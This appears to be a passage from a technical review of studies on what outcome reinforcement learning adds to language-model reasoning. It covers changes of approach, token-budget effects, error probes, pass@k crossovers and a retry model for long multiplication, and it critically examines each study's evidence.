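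GPT-4o's labels were consistent across five versions of its instructions. They agreed on at least 98% of traces, although high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all traces contain no change of approach. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.66 to 0.77.

The comparison with human labels is limited. Six volunteers labeled 20 traces, and GPT-4o matched the majority on 18 of them (κ = 0.79). Pairs of volunteers agreed only 70% of the time (κ = 0.42), so the majority label was uncertain. The volunteers also had instructions to ignore small arithmetic fixes, while GPT-4o's instructions allowed it to count the correction of an earlier idea.

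This method would miss changes of approach that have no cue word. Human readers checked 100 mathematics traces without one and found no changes. But zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is as high as the rate of labeled changes on mathematics for that model, so the real number of changes could be about double the labeled number.

### Accuracy with and without a change

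Changes of approach appeared in 6.31% of all traces. About 70% of them came from Rush Hour puzzles, where almost every attempt failed. Excluding Rush Hour, about 2.8% of traces contained a change. Across all tasks, traces with a change were right 6.6% of the time, compared with 29.0% for the rest, but this comparison is misleading because Rush Hour supplied most of the changes.

The table separates the tasks. Accuracies are percentages, and gaps are in points.

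| Model and task | Traces with a change (%) | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change | Raw gap | Same-problem gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.65 | 32.7 | 14.4 | −18.3 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.50 | 66.1 | 28.2 | −37.9 | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.04 | 45.7 | 28.2 | −17.6 | −5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.22 | 9.6 | 20.1 | +10.5 | +3.3 |
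| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last column comes from a logistic regression that compares traces on the same problem by giving each problem its own baseline. On mathematics, this removes more than half of the gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B and more than three quarters for Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the raw gap therefore arose because the models changed approach more often on hard problems, but a gap of 5 to 8 points remains.

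Changing approach did not become an advantage later in training. The raw gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed near zero or below at each plotted checkpoint. The researchers also report that changes did not become more frequent. A regression at temperature 0.7 gives a same-problem gap of −6.2 points on mathematics, but it estimates one average effect for the whole run, so the evidence about the trend comes from the plot of raw gaps.

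The much smaller same-problem gaps that an appendix lists for Qwen2.5-1.5B at lower temperatures are probably not same-problem comparisons, because each equals the raw gap multiplied by the share of traces with a change of approach. On mathematics at temperature 0, for example, the listed gap is −0.4 points, and −23.6 × 1.87% = −0.44. For the two larger models, the same-problem gap was between −4.0 and −8.4 points at every temperature.

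### The crossword exception

Crosswords were the only task where traces with a change of approach were more accurate overall than traces without one. Their advantage was largest at temperature 0, where they were 36.6% accurate, compared with 8.3% for the others. At temperature 0.7, they were less accurate (7.3% versus 11.8%). When traces are compared on the same problem, the overall gap is +3.3 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

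Some of the successful changes of approach on crosswords may be copied from the prompt. It includes a worked solution to the INSOLE clue, in which the solver tries a hidden word, rejects it, and then finds the answer by joining IN and SOLE. The same clue is in the test set, and one of the successful changes that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro print is a trace on this clue that repeats the worked solution almost word for word.

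This could matter a great deal, because only about 72 crossword traces at temperature 0 contained a change and were right. The model attempted each clue 160 times at that temperature, so copying on one clue could account for many of these traces.

Another table in the paper gives the overall crossword gap as −6.2 points instead of +10.5, apparently for the same 83,200 traces, so the crossword result is poor evidence that changing approach helps.

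### Trouble as a cause of changing course

The gap on mathematics doesn't show that changing approach does harm, because a model is more likely to change approach when its reasoning is already going wrong. In one trace given to the volunteers, for example, the problem asks how many values *a* can take if *a* < *b*, their greatest common divisor is 210 and their least common multiple is 210³. The model leaves out the factor 7, mishandles the exponents and concludes that *a* and *b* are both 210. It then notices that *a* must be smaller than *b*, tries another approach and concludes that there are infinitely many values. The right answer is 8. GPT-4o labeled this as a change of approach, but the model had made mistakes well before the change.

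Comparing traces on the same problem doesn't solve this, since some attempts at a problem go better than others. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at one problem:

| Invented attempts | Number | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Going well, approach kept | 80 | 72 |
| In trouble, approach kept | 10 | 0 |
| In trouble, approach changed | 10 | 3 |

Attempts in which the model changed its approach were right 30% of the time, and attempts without a change were right 80% of the time (72 of 90). Changing approach still helped, because every attempt that was going wrong and stuck with the same approach failed.

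Two results in the study suggest that this is at least part of the explanation. The first concerns entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token:

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens and *p* is the probability of each. Among the fifth of Qwen2.5-1.5B's mathematics traces with the highest average entropy, the raw gap was −7.4 points, compared with −22.9 for the rest. The same-problem comparison found no reliable difference among the high-entropy traces. So changing approach looks less harmful when the comparison is with other traces in which the model was also unsure. Average entropy is only a rough sign of trouble, though.

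For the second result, the models attempted each problem again. When Qwen2.5-7B had changed its approach on the first attempt at temperature 0.7, its second attempt was right 45% of the time, compared with 65% when it hadn't. If the second attempt was a fresh start, the earlier change can't have caused that gap, so the problems on which the model changed its approach must have been harder.

Studies of other models find the same association and have the same limitation. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that words such as "wait" and "alternatively" are more common on harder datasets and in wrong answers. *SmartSwitch* (2025) finds that models more often abandon a line of thought within 100 tokens on harder MATH-500 problems and when their final answer is wrong, though it adds that switching is not harmful in itself.

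Comparing whole models can reverse the pattern. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), three open-weight models all switched strategy more often as problems got harder. Kimi K2.6 went from 1.45 switches per 1,000 tokens on the easiest level to 3.41 on the hardest. But Kimi K2.6 also switched the most overall and solved the most problems, while DeepSeek V4 Pro switched the least and solved the fewest. Three models are too few to show that switching helps, but the results show that a model can switch often and still have high accuracy.

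The effect may also depend on the task. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that backtracking hurt on factual questions and helped on counterfactual arithmetic.

### The most that changes could have contributed

The share of traces that contain a change of approach and end in a correct answer is an upper bound on how much these changes can raise average accuracy, because a change can only have corrected a trace that meets both conditions. This bound holds even if we don't know whether a given change helps or harms. The table gives this share for mathematics at temperature 0, averaged over all checkpoints. The researchers measured the gains from RL in the same setting.

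| Model | Gain from RL (points) | Traces with a change (%) | Traces with a change that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 8.2 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

Even if every correct answer that followed a change of approach was correct because of that change, such changes added at most half a point of accuracy. Doubling that to allow for changes without a cue word still leaves most of the gain unexplained. RL might also have made harmful changes rarer, but changes of any kind appeared in only about 2% of these traces, so this could not have added much more than 2 points.

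This is the study's most useful evidence about where RL gains come from, and the confound doesn't affect it. Nearly all of the improvement must have come from traces where the model kept to one approach or changed it in a way the labeling missed. The method was not designed to count small corrections within an approach, so these could still have contributed.

### Forcing the model to reconsider

One way around the confound is to intervene, so that when the model changes course no longer depends on the difficulties it runs into. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) proposed making changes less likely by lowering the probability of words such as "alternatively" for a set number of tokens after each new thought begins. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro instead prompted the model to reconsider every answer. After each first attempt, they queried it again with the same settings and added "Wait, we need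 to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step."

On mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Out of 320,000 pairs of attempts, the second attempt corrected a wrong answer in 50,574 and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 23,500. On crosswords, the two counts were nearly equal, at 5,380 and 5,004.

The larger models disagreed with each other:

| Model, mathematics | First attempt (%) | Second attempt (%) | Wrong answers repaired (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) |
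|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2 | 40.6 | 23 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1 | 61.1 | 34 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2 | 40.0 | 22 | 37 |

Llama lost 4.2 points, so prompting a model to reconsider every answer doesn't always help. The smallest model changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rate as it corrected wrong ones, and it gained only because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At those rates, a model that got more than about half of its first answers right would have lost accuracy by reconsidering.

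The paper doesn't report a second attempt without the cue, so it is unclear what produced the gain. The researchers tried three other cues, but in each one they told the model that its reasoning might be wrong. A neutral instruction would have been a better control.

The description also does not make clear whether the model could see its first attempt when it made the second. If it couldn't, a repeat without the cue would be about as accurate as the first attempt on average, so the gain would come from the new wording of the prompt and not from the model reconsidering its answer. If it could see the first attempt, the second gave it more space to work through the problem and another chance to state its answer in the required form. Either might help even without a prompt to reconsider.

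*Reflective Confidence* (2025) found that, in its system, asking the model to reflect on what had gone wrong worked better than the control, a plain restart. The method samples 32 solutions to each problem and intervenes when the model's confidence drops. Discarding those solutions gave an accuracy of 73.3%, restarting them gave 76.7%, and reflection gave 83.3%. Restarting corrected 35.4% of the failing solutions, and reflection corrected 65.8%. However, the accuracy figures would fit a test of 30 problems, in which case reflection solved only two more than restarting did.

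d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also argue that reconsidering works best when the model is uncertain. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 15.4 points on the fifth of traces with the highest entropy and 5.8 on the rest. Part of this difference arises because uncertain answers are more often wrong, which leaves more to repair. Once the researchers took the problem and the first result into account, entropy no longer predicted success on the second attempt in the full set of mathematics traces. It did in a smaller test with the three other cues, so the evidence is mixed.

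### Short traces and inconsistent figures

These models had much tighter token limits than the reasoning models discussed earlier. The mathematics prompt allowed 750 tokens, whereas Qwen3-8B averaged about 15,000 in the early-stopping test by Kang and colleagues. A model can seldom finish a solution, find an error and solve the problem again in 750 tokens. The limit may partly explain the low rate of changes in approach, and RL could not have taught the models to recheck their work at length within it.

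The mathematics prompt also told the models to repeat their steps if they spotted an error, and the crossword prompt gave them a sentence to use that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". The models may therefore have made some changes because the prompt told them to, which makes it harder to tell what RL added. On crosswords, the reward also included a bonus for longer reasoning, so the training was not pure outcome RL.

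To see whether the results extend to stronger models, the researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o on the same tasks. The main text and the table it refers to disagree on how often DeepSeek-R1 changed approach on MATH-500. The text gives 0.40% to 0.60%, depending on the temperature, while the table gives 4.70% to 5.17%. At every temperature in that table, traces with a change were less accurate (17% to 25%) than traces without one (53% to 56%).

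Even the higher rate is probably too low for DeepSeek-R1 in normal use. If the researchers applied the same cutoff as before, GPT-4o received only the first 4,096 characters of each trace, or roughly a thousand tokens. DeepSeek-R1 also solved only 51% to 54% of the problems, while Kang and colleagues measured 98.4% on the same benchmark for its update, DeepSeek-R1-0528. The prompt's token limit or the strict matching of answers may have lowered its score. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often a large reasoning model changes its approach when it has enough tokens to do so.

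## Twenty released models: finishing in time, being right, and solving new problems

A token limit can change a model's score without changing how well it reasons, because a model that is cut off while rechecking a right answer usually gets no credit. RL can therefore raise accuracy just by teaching the model to stop sooner. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang compared 20 released RL models with their starting models to measure how much of the benefit comes from finishing in time.

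The 20 RL models have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and were all trained on competition mathematics. Their starting models all wrote long reasoning traces already. Yang tested the models on MATH-500 and on 300 physics problems. Physics made up at most about 1% of nearly every training set with a published breakdown. Each model attempted each problem eight times under several token budgets, including its training limit, the longest response that its own RL run allowed.

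### The three parts of a gain

A solution is finished if it ends within the budget. Because an unfinished solution scores zero,

pass@1 = share finished × accuracy once finished

RL can change either factor, which gives two parts of the gain:

finishing = change in share finished × RL model's accuracy once finished

reliability = starting model's share finished × change in accuracy once finished

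A training run of Yang's own provides an example. It applied outcome RL to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on physics problems, with a limit of about 12,000 tokens. On 87 hard problems kept out of training, the share of finished solutions rose from 39% to 69%, while accuracy once finished stayed at 38%:

finishing = (0.69 − 0.39) × 0.38 = 0.114

reliability = 0.39 × (0.38 − 0.38) = 0

The gain calculated from the formulas is about 11 points, all of it from finishing in time. The measured score rose about 10 points, from 0.16 to 0.26. The difference probably comes from rounding and from partial credit on problems with several answers.

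The third part, reach, is for problems that only the RL model can solve. A model leaves a problem unsolved if all eight of its attempts finish and all eight are wrong. Let *U* be the problems that the starting model leaves unsolved, *U*′ those that the RL model leaves unsolved, and *n* the number of problems in the test. Then

reach = (RL model's pass@1 summed over *U* − starting model's pass@1 summed over *U*′) ÷ *n*

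The subtraction corrects for luck. A model that solves a problem one time in ten fails all eight attempts 43% of the time, so each model will seem to solve a few problems that the other can't. Yang computes finishing and reliability on the problems outside *U* and adds the subtracted amount back to reliability, so that the three parts add up exactly to the change in pass@1.

### Results at tight and generous budgets

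At budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how often models finished accounted for 82% of the change in pass@1. The starting models finished only 12% to 65% of their physics solutions at these budgets, which left plenty of room to improve. The 82% includes losses as well as gains. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter RL models, which had trained with long limits, finished less often than their starting models at these budgets and scored lower.

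The results change when each pair of models gets the full training limit. The table shows physics results for six of the 20 pairs, with the last four columns in percentage points.

| RL model | Training limit (tokens) | Finished, before → after RL (%) | Finishing | Reliability | Reach | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 | 8,000 | 45 → 99 | +20.3 | −2.6 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek | 16,000 | 82 → 98 | +6.3 | +3.2 | −0.3 | 9.2 |
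| DeepMath | 24,000 | 94 → 99 | +2.5 | +5.2 | +0.7 | 8.4 |
| QuestA | 24,000 | 98 → 81 | −3.6 | +5.1 | +0.6 | 2.1 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 32,000 | 99 → 96 | −0.8 | +5.0 | +0.9 | 5.1 |
| Polaris-4B | 52,000 | 100 → 96 | −1.6 | +2.1 | +0.5 | 0.9 |

In 16 of the 20 pairs, the starting model already finished at least 93% of its solutions within the training limit. The RL models in those pairs gained an average of 3.2 points from reliability and 0.2 from finishing. In the other four pairs, they gained an average of 7.8 points from finishing and 0.2 from reliability. Reach added an average of 0.3 points across all 20 pairs.

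ProRL v2's apparent drop in reliability is probably a side effect of finishing more solutions. The additional solutions it finished tended to be on harder problems, which lowered its accuracy among finished solutions. Yang therefore made a matched comparison, using only problems where both models finished at least seven of their eight attempts. By this measure, reliability contributed +2.3 points instead of −2.6. Matched reliability also rose in all 16 pairs that had enough tokens, and in 12 of them the increase was too large to attribute to chance.

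Some of the reliability gain comes from how answers were graded. A language model compared right and wrong solutions on 40 problems where RL improved reliability, and on 12 of them the solutions differed only in the form of the answer or in how the grading program scored it. But when Yang had a more flexible judge regrade the answers, the reliability gain shrank by only about 8%.

On 26 of the remaining problems, the language model identified a step that made the RL model's solution right. The starting model had also written that step, even in solutions that ended wrong, but on 17 of the 26 problems those wrong solutions didn't carry it through. The RL models were apparently better at carrying through ideas that the starting models already had. They may have made fewer slips or caught more of them, but the reliability figure doesn't show which.

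### How stopping sooner can look like better correction

The accuracy gained by finishing in time overlaps with both first-answer gains and net-correction gains. Suppose a starting model writes 100 solutions under a tight budget. It finishes 60, of which 45 are right from the first answer on. Of the 40 that the budget cuts off, the model had already stated the right answer in 15 and was rechecking it, had stated a wrong answer in 5, and had not reached an answer in 20. The table shows two ways RL could help.

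| Out of 100 invented solutions | Starting model | RL teaches it to stop rechecking | RL teaches it to reach answers sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Accuracy once finished | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| First answer right | 60 | 60 | 75 |
| Final answer right | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| Net correction | −15 | 0 | −15 |

Both kinds of training raise accuracy by 15 points, entirely because the model finishes within the token limit more often. In the middle column, first-answer accuracy stays the same and the whole gain appears as net correction. This is because the model has stopped losing right answers to the token limit, and it hasn't corrected any mistakes. In the last column, the whole gain appears as better first answers, although the model may have learned no new mathematics.

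The two MiroMind models hardly changed in net correction, so if finishing contributed to their gains, it probably did so through first answers.

Yang did not record where in each trace the first answer appeared, so the study doesn't show which of these routes RL usually takes. The 8-billion-parameter training run offers some evidence for the first route. RL halved the number of words such as "wait" and "actually" in each solution. On the 49 problems that the model finished at least once both before and after training, the accuracy of its finished solutions did not change, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

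Much of the rechecking that disappeared therefore probably did little good. But the words may have become rarer partly because the solutions got shorter. RL could also have improved the model's first answers enough to make up for corrections it no longer made.

Yang also tested whether the starting models could solve the problems they had failed to finish. Yang used four of the eight attempts to pick problems on which the RL model finished more often and scored higher at a tight budget. Yang took the scores from the other four attempts, so that the lucky results that got a problem picked would not also inflate its score. The starting models then attempted the same problems with 64,000 tokens.

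| Budget at which the RL model did better | RL model's score (%) | Starting model's score (%) | Starting model's score with 64,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 68 | 44 | 80 |
| 8,000 | 65 | 38 | 59 |

More tokens closed the whole gap on the first set of problems and over three quarters of it on the second. So most of what RL had added at these budgets was the ability to finish in time. The starting models may have already found the answer when they were cut off, or they may have worked it out with the extra tokens. The test doesn't distinguish between the two.

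When a developer reports only a pass@1 score, readers can't separate these effects. Yang recommends publishing the share of finished solutions next to the score, and comparing an RL model with its starting model only at or above the training limit.

### Probing for planted mistakes in OLMo-2-1B

If RL makes a model better at noticing mistakes, its internal activity might show them more clearly as training goes on. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* found no such improvement during an RL run of OLMo-2-1B, although the model's accuracy on grade-school word problems rose by 3.3 points. The paper calls this measure first-try accuracy, but it is pass@1, not the accuracy of the model's first answer.

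The researchers took problems that the model had solved, planted an error in an early step, and had the model write the rest again. The error was an operand increased by 3, a swapped operation or a rescaled result. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity, to tell faulty solutions from correct ones. They scored the probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random faulty solution as more likely to be faulty than a random correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

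The score for the increased operand stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, and that variation is within the margin of error. The other two kinds of error showed no reliable trend either.

A flat result could mean that the method can't detect changes from training, so the researchers used the same kind of probe to tell early checkpoints from late ones. The probe scored 0.93 at the final answer, where RL had left a clear trace in the model's activity. It scored close to chance at the reasoning steps, where RL had left almost no trace.

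This fits the idea that RL helped the model choose among solutions it could already produce. But the probe had little room to improve. With more training examples, it scored 0.98 at the layer where it worked best, so the model already represented these simple errors very clearly. The model's solutions also averaged only about 180 tokens, which leaves almost no space for the rechecking that larger reasoning models do.

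### Whether RL adds new abilities

The low figure for reach agrees with a well-known result. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RL models with their starting models on mathematics, code and visual problems. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version within 128 attempts.

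An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Starting model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 1% | 0.01% |
| Average pass@1 | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 51% |

The RL model is almost three times as accurate on a single attempt, but it has nearly lost the ability to solve problem B. Yue and colleagues saw a similar trade-off during one training run: pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. They concluded that the starting model limits what an RL model can solve. Imitating a stronger model's traces, however, raised that limit.

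With hundreds of attempts, a model may also get the right answer from bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the starting model's solutions to the AIME problems it rarely solved. Five of the six problems they could judge had at least one sound solution.

Their result does not show whether RL raises accuracy through better first answers or through self-correction. The starting model's rare successes can include a mistake that the model corrected, and the ones Yue and colleagues print for the hardest AIME problems are long and contain reflection. If RL made successful rechecking more frequent, pass@1 would rise, but this test would still show no new ability.

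A tight token limit can also hide a starting model's advantage over its RL-trained version. In a separate study, *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Chen Yang (2026) tested the RL model DeepScaleR-1.5B and its starting model on the same 1,000 problems. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the starting model ran out of tokens in 30.6% of its attempts and the RL model in 12.2%, and the starting model never took the lead. With 32,000 tokens, those figures fell to 5.6% and 0.4%, and the starting model clearly led at large numbers of attempts.

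Chen Yang also found that many reported crossovers are too small to distinguish from chance, including three of the four tested from Yue and colleagues' study. Two RL models with 1.5 billion parameters did fall about 2 points behind their starting model at 128 attempts on 1,060 other competition problems with 32,000 tokens, but two with 7 billion parameters showed no reliable loss.

The losses came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which the RL model had settled on one wrong answer. For example, the starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On most of the lost problems, the RL model failed even when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue. RL can therefore raise average accuracy while making a particular mistake harder to correct.

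### Long training runs and new problems

The developers of ProRL, a prolonged RL run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reported that long training makes new problems solvable. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, checked this by allowing at least 1,000 attempts at each problem. ProRL v2 solved 48 problems that its reference model never solved, but failed on 175 that the reference model solved.

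Of the 48 new problems, 39 were outside mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, an earlier version of ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts. On a hard graph-coloring task, RL raised accuracy on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. That improvement is large and useful, but it doesn't count as a new ability by this measure.

Yang found few new abilities in physics. Among 144 problems that only an RL model had solved in eight attempts, there were just five on which every available answer from the starting model was wrong in substance. ProRL v2 had solved two of those five.

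Reach also leaves out some problems, because a problem counts as unsolved only if the starting model finishes all eight attempts. Including problems that the starting model never solved but sometimes failed to finish would raise ProRL v2's reach from about zero to 6.7 points. The starting model might have solved some of those with more tokens, so the true figure is probably in between.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that both sides are right about different stages of training. Early on, RL concentrates on solutions that already work and may lose others. With prolonged training, it begins to find new ones. Wu and colleagues saw the reverse order in a 300-step run. On two benchmarks, the model could solve more problems partway through than at the start, but fewer by the end. That run may be too short to test the proposal, though, since ProRL v2 trained for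 3,000 steps.

New abilities are hard to acquire because a model has no successes to learn from on problems just beyond its ability, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025), GRPO made only two more problems solvable in the training set and none in the test set.

*PRISM* (2026) reports a more positive result for code. During RL, Granite-3.3, an 8-billion-parameter model, steadily raised its pass rate on problems it had never solved before. However, a model with a measured pass rate of zero can still have a small chance of success, and practice on easier problems may also have helped with harder ones.

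One remedy is to take more attempts at each problem during training. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training a ProRL model whose progress had stalled after 3,000 steps. When they increased the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512, the model's mathematics scores began to rise again. They argue that some apparent limits of RL come from sampling too little. For example, if a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, the chance of at least one success is about 3% with 16 attempts and about 64% with 512.

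*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found a similar threshold in an artificial task where a model had to learn a new action. RL only strengthened what the model already preferred when too few groups of attempts contained a success with that action. With enough successes, the model learned the action and also applied it under other rules. In a preliminary analysis of OLMo-3-7B, the paper also found that post-training made the model more likely to switch to another option after a failure.

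## A multiplication experiment in which retrying matters

Retrying after a wrong answer improves an RL-trained model's accuracy far more on long multiplication than on competition mathematics. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply, using either RL or imitation, and tested it on longer numbers than it had seen in training. The RL version stayed accurate on much longer numbers than the imitation version did. The researchers attribute this mainly to the RL version having learned when to reject an answer and try again. Their result is the strongest evidence against the view that RL gains come from better first answers.

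### Testing beyond the training range

According to their appendix, Zhao and colleagues trained on 20,000 problems, half of them 4×5 (a four-digit number times a five-digit one) and half 5×4, but the main text gives the training sizes as 3×3 and 3×4. Either way, problems of 3×6 and above are outside the training range.

The experiment compared three versions of the model. The first was trained to imitate worked solutions that go straight to the answer. The second was trained to imitate solutions that can include several attempts, in which the writer notices a mistake and starts again. The third was trained with GRPO on its own solutions, eight per problem. Each version was then tested once on each of 100 problems of each size. The table gives accuracy in percent.

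| Version | 3×3 | 3×4 | 3×5 | 3×6 | 3×7 | 3×8 | 3×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74 | 34 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| SFT without retries | 75 | 32 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SFT with retries | 96 | 92 | 94 | 49 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| RL | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 | 72 | 53 | 34 |

Up to 3×5, RL and SFT with retries are equally good. At 3×6 the SFT model drops to 49% while the RL model stays at 90%, and at 3×9 the SFT model scores 0% and the RL model 34%. With 100 problems per size, the margin of error is at most about 10 points, so chance can't explain these gaps.

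The SFT model failed at 3×6 problems, which contain a six-digit number, longer than any number in the training set. The failure wasn't due to more work, since a 3×6 problem requires 18 single-digit products, fewer than the 20 in a 4×5 problem.

### A formula for attempting and retrying

To separate the quality of attempts from the decision to retry, Zhao and colleagues describe a model by three probabilities:

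- *p* is the chance that an attempt gives the right answer
- *a* is the chance that the model stops after a right answer
- *b* is the chance that the model tries again after a wrong answer

In each round, the model stops on a right answer with probability *pa*. It tries again with probability *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*, and the next round works in the same way. Adding up the chances of stopping on a right answer in the first round, the second and so on gives

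accuracy = *pa* ÷ [1 − *p*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *p*)*b*]

Suppose *p* = 0.2, *a* = 0.98 and *b* = 0.5. The accuracy is then 0.196 ÷ (1 − 0.004 − 0.4), or about 33%. If the model never retries after a wrong answer, *b* = 0 and the accuracy is 0.196 ÷ 0.996, or about 20%. Retrying after half of the wrong answers adds about 13 percentage points.

The formula is easier to interpret when written in odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

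final odds = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [*a* ÷ (1 − *b*)]

The first factor is the odds that one attempt is correct, which are 0.25 in the example. The second is the effect of the model's decisions, which multiply those odds by 1.96. Retrying helps whenever *a* + *b* is greater than 1, so the model only has to judge its answers better than chance. But if the odds on one attempt are close to zero, they stay close to zero after the multiplication.

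### Better attempts or better retrying

Zhao and colleagues estimated *p* from first attempts, and *a* and *b* from how often the model stopped or retried. In the RL model, *p* fell from about 80% within the training range to below 20% on the largest problems. The model nearly always stopped on right answers, and *b* stayed between 40% and 60% even far outside the training range. The SFT model also stopped on right answers, but outside the training range its *b* fell towards zero and its *p* fell faster than the RL model's. The researchers conclude that RL's advantage comes mainly from the decision to retry.

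One can test this by swapping the two models' habits. Because the values were reported as ranges, the calculation below assumes *a* = 0.98 for both models, *b* = 0.5 for the RL model and *b* = 0 for the SFT model, then works backwards from each measured accuracy to *p*. The middle columns are therefore estimates. All figures are percentages.

| Size | SFT model, measured | SFT attempts with RL retrying | RL attempts with SFT retrying | RL model, measured |
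|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×6 | 49 | 66 | 82 | 90 |
| 3×7 | 4 | 8 | 56 | 72 |
| 3×8 | 1 | 2 | 36 | 53 |
| 3×9 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 34 |

At every size, better attempts help the SFT model more than better retrying does. At 3×7, for example, giving the SFT model the RL model's retrying would raise its accuracy from 4% to 8%, while giving it the RL model's attempts would raise it to 56%. To reach 72% by retrying alone, the SFT model would have to reject about 98% of its wrong answers. Setting the RL model's *b* to 0.6 narrows the difference but doesn't reverse it in any row.

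The formula therefore doesn't imply that RL's advantage lies mainly in retrying. Zhao and colleagues themselves write in their introduction that the quality of attempts is the main limit on performance outside the training range.

Retrying still matters a good deal. By the same estimates, the RL model's first attempt at 3×9 is right about 21% of the time and its final answer 34% of the time, a net correction of about 13 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 1% at this size. If Qwen never retried, correction accounts for about 40% of the gain from RL, or between 30% and 50% if *b* is between 0.4 and 0.6. Correction's share of the gain is about 33% at 3×8, 22% at 3×7 and 9% at 3×6. In the two MiroMind models it was 1% and 6%.

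It is unclear from the description whether RL started directly from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or from an SFT version. But the SFT versions also score close to zero at 3×7 and above, so the shares for the larger sizes would hardly change.

Zhao and colleagues detect retries by looking for phrases such as "Let me recompute" or "I made a mistake", followed by a new attempt. If a model fixes a digit without such a phrase, the fix counts as part of the same attempt, so *p* may include some early self-correction.

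### The theory of why RL improves retrying

Zhao and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that RL should improve the decision to retry more than the attempts. They divide a trace into attempts, which contain the working and an answer, and decisions, in which the model either stops or tries again. One network writes both, so the division exists only in the analysis. The log-probability of a trace is then a sum of two parts:

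log P(trace) = Σ log P(attempt) + Σ log P(decision)

GRPO multiplies the whole sum by the trace's advantage, so attempts and decisions receive the same multiplier. The researchers state this in their first theorem and call it balanced gradient attribution.

The second theorem concerns the KL penalty, a charge that many RL runs impose for drifting from the starting model. For each token, the charge compares the trained model's probability with the starting model's:

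penalty for a trace = Σ log [P(token, trained model) ÷ P(token, starting model)]

An attempt of 300 tokens adds 300 terms to this sum, while a decision, which they treat as a single token, adds one. If all tokens drift by similar amounts, the penalty on the attempt is about 300 times as large. The penalty would therefore keep attempts close to the starting model but leave decisions almost free to change. Since the reward pushes both to change, decisions should improve more.

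The first theorem is correct but says little, because it restates the fact that GRPO gives every token in a trace the same advantage. An equal multiplier doesn't produce equal learning. Suppose, as in a worked example in their appendix, that one adjustable number controls each of the three probabilities through a logistic curve. The odds formula then shows how strongly each number affects the log-odds of a right final answer:

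| Number behind | Effect of a small increase | With *a* = 0.98 and *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 1 | 1 |
| *b* | *b* | 0.5 |
| *a* | 1 − *a* | 0.02 |

In this case, an outcome reward pushes twice as hard on the attempts as on the decision to retry. If the model almost never retries, the reward hardly pushes on retrying. So without the KL penalty, their own formula predicts that attempts improve first.

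The penalty argument depends on several assumptions. The tokens in an attempt may not all drift equally, and in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* about 4% of positions accounted for most of an RL gain. A decision is also longer than one token if the model announces it with "I made a mistake". A decision to retry leads to another long attempt with its own penalty. The proof includes this later penalty, so only the immediate penalty on a decision is small.

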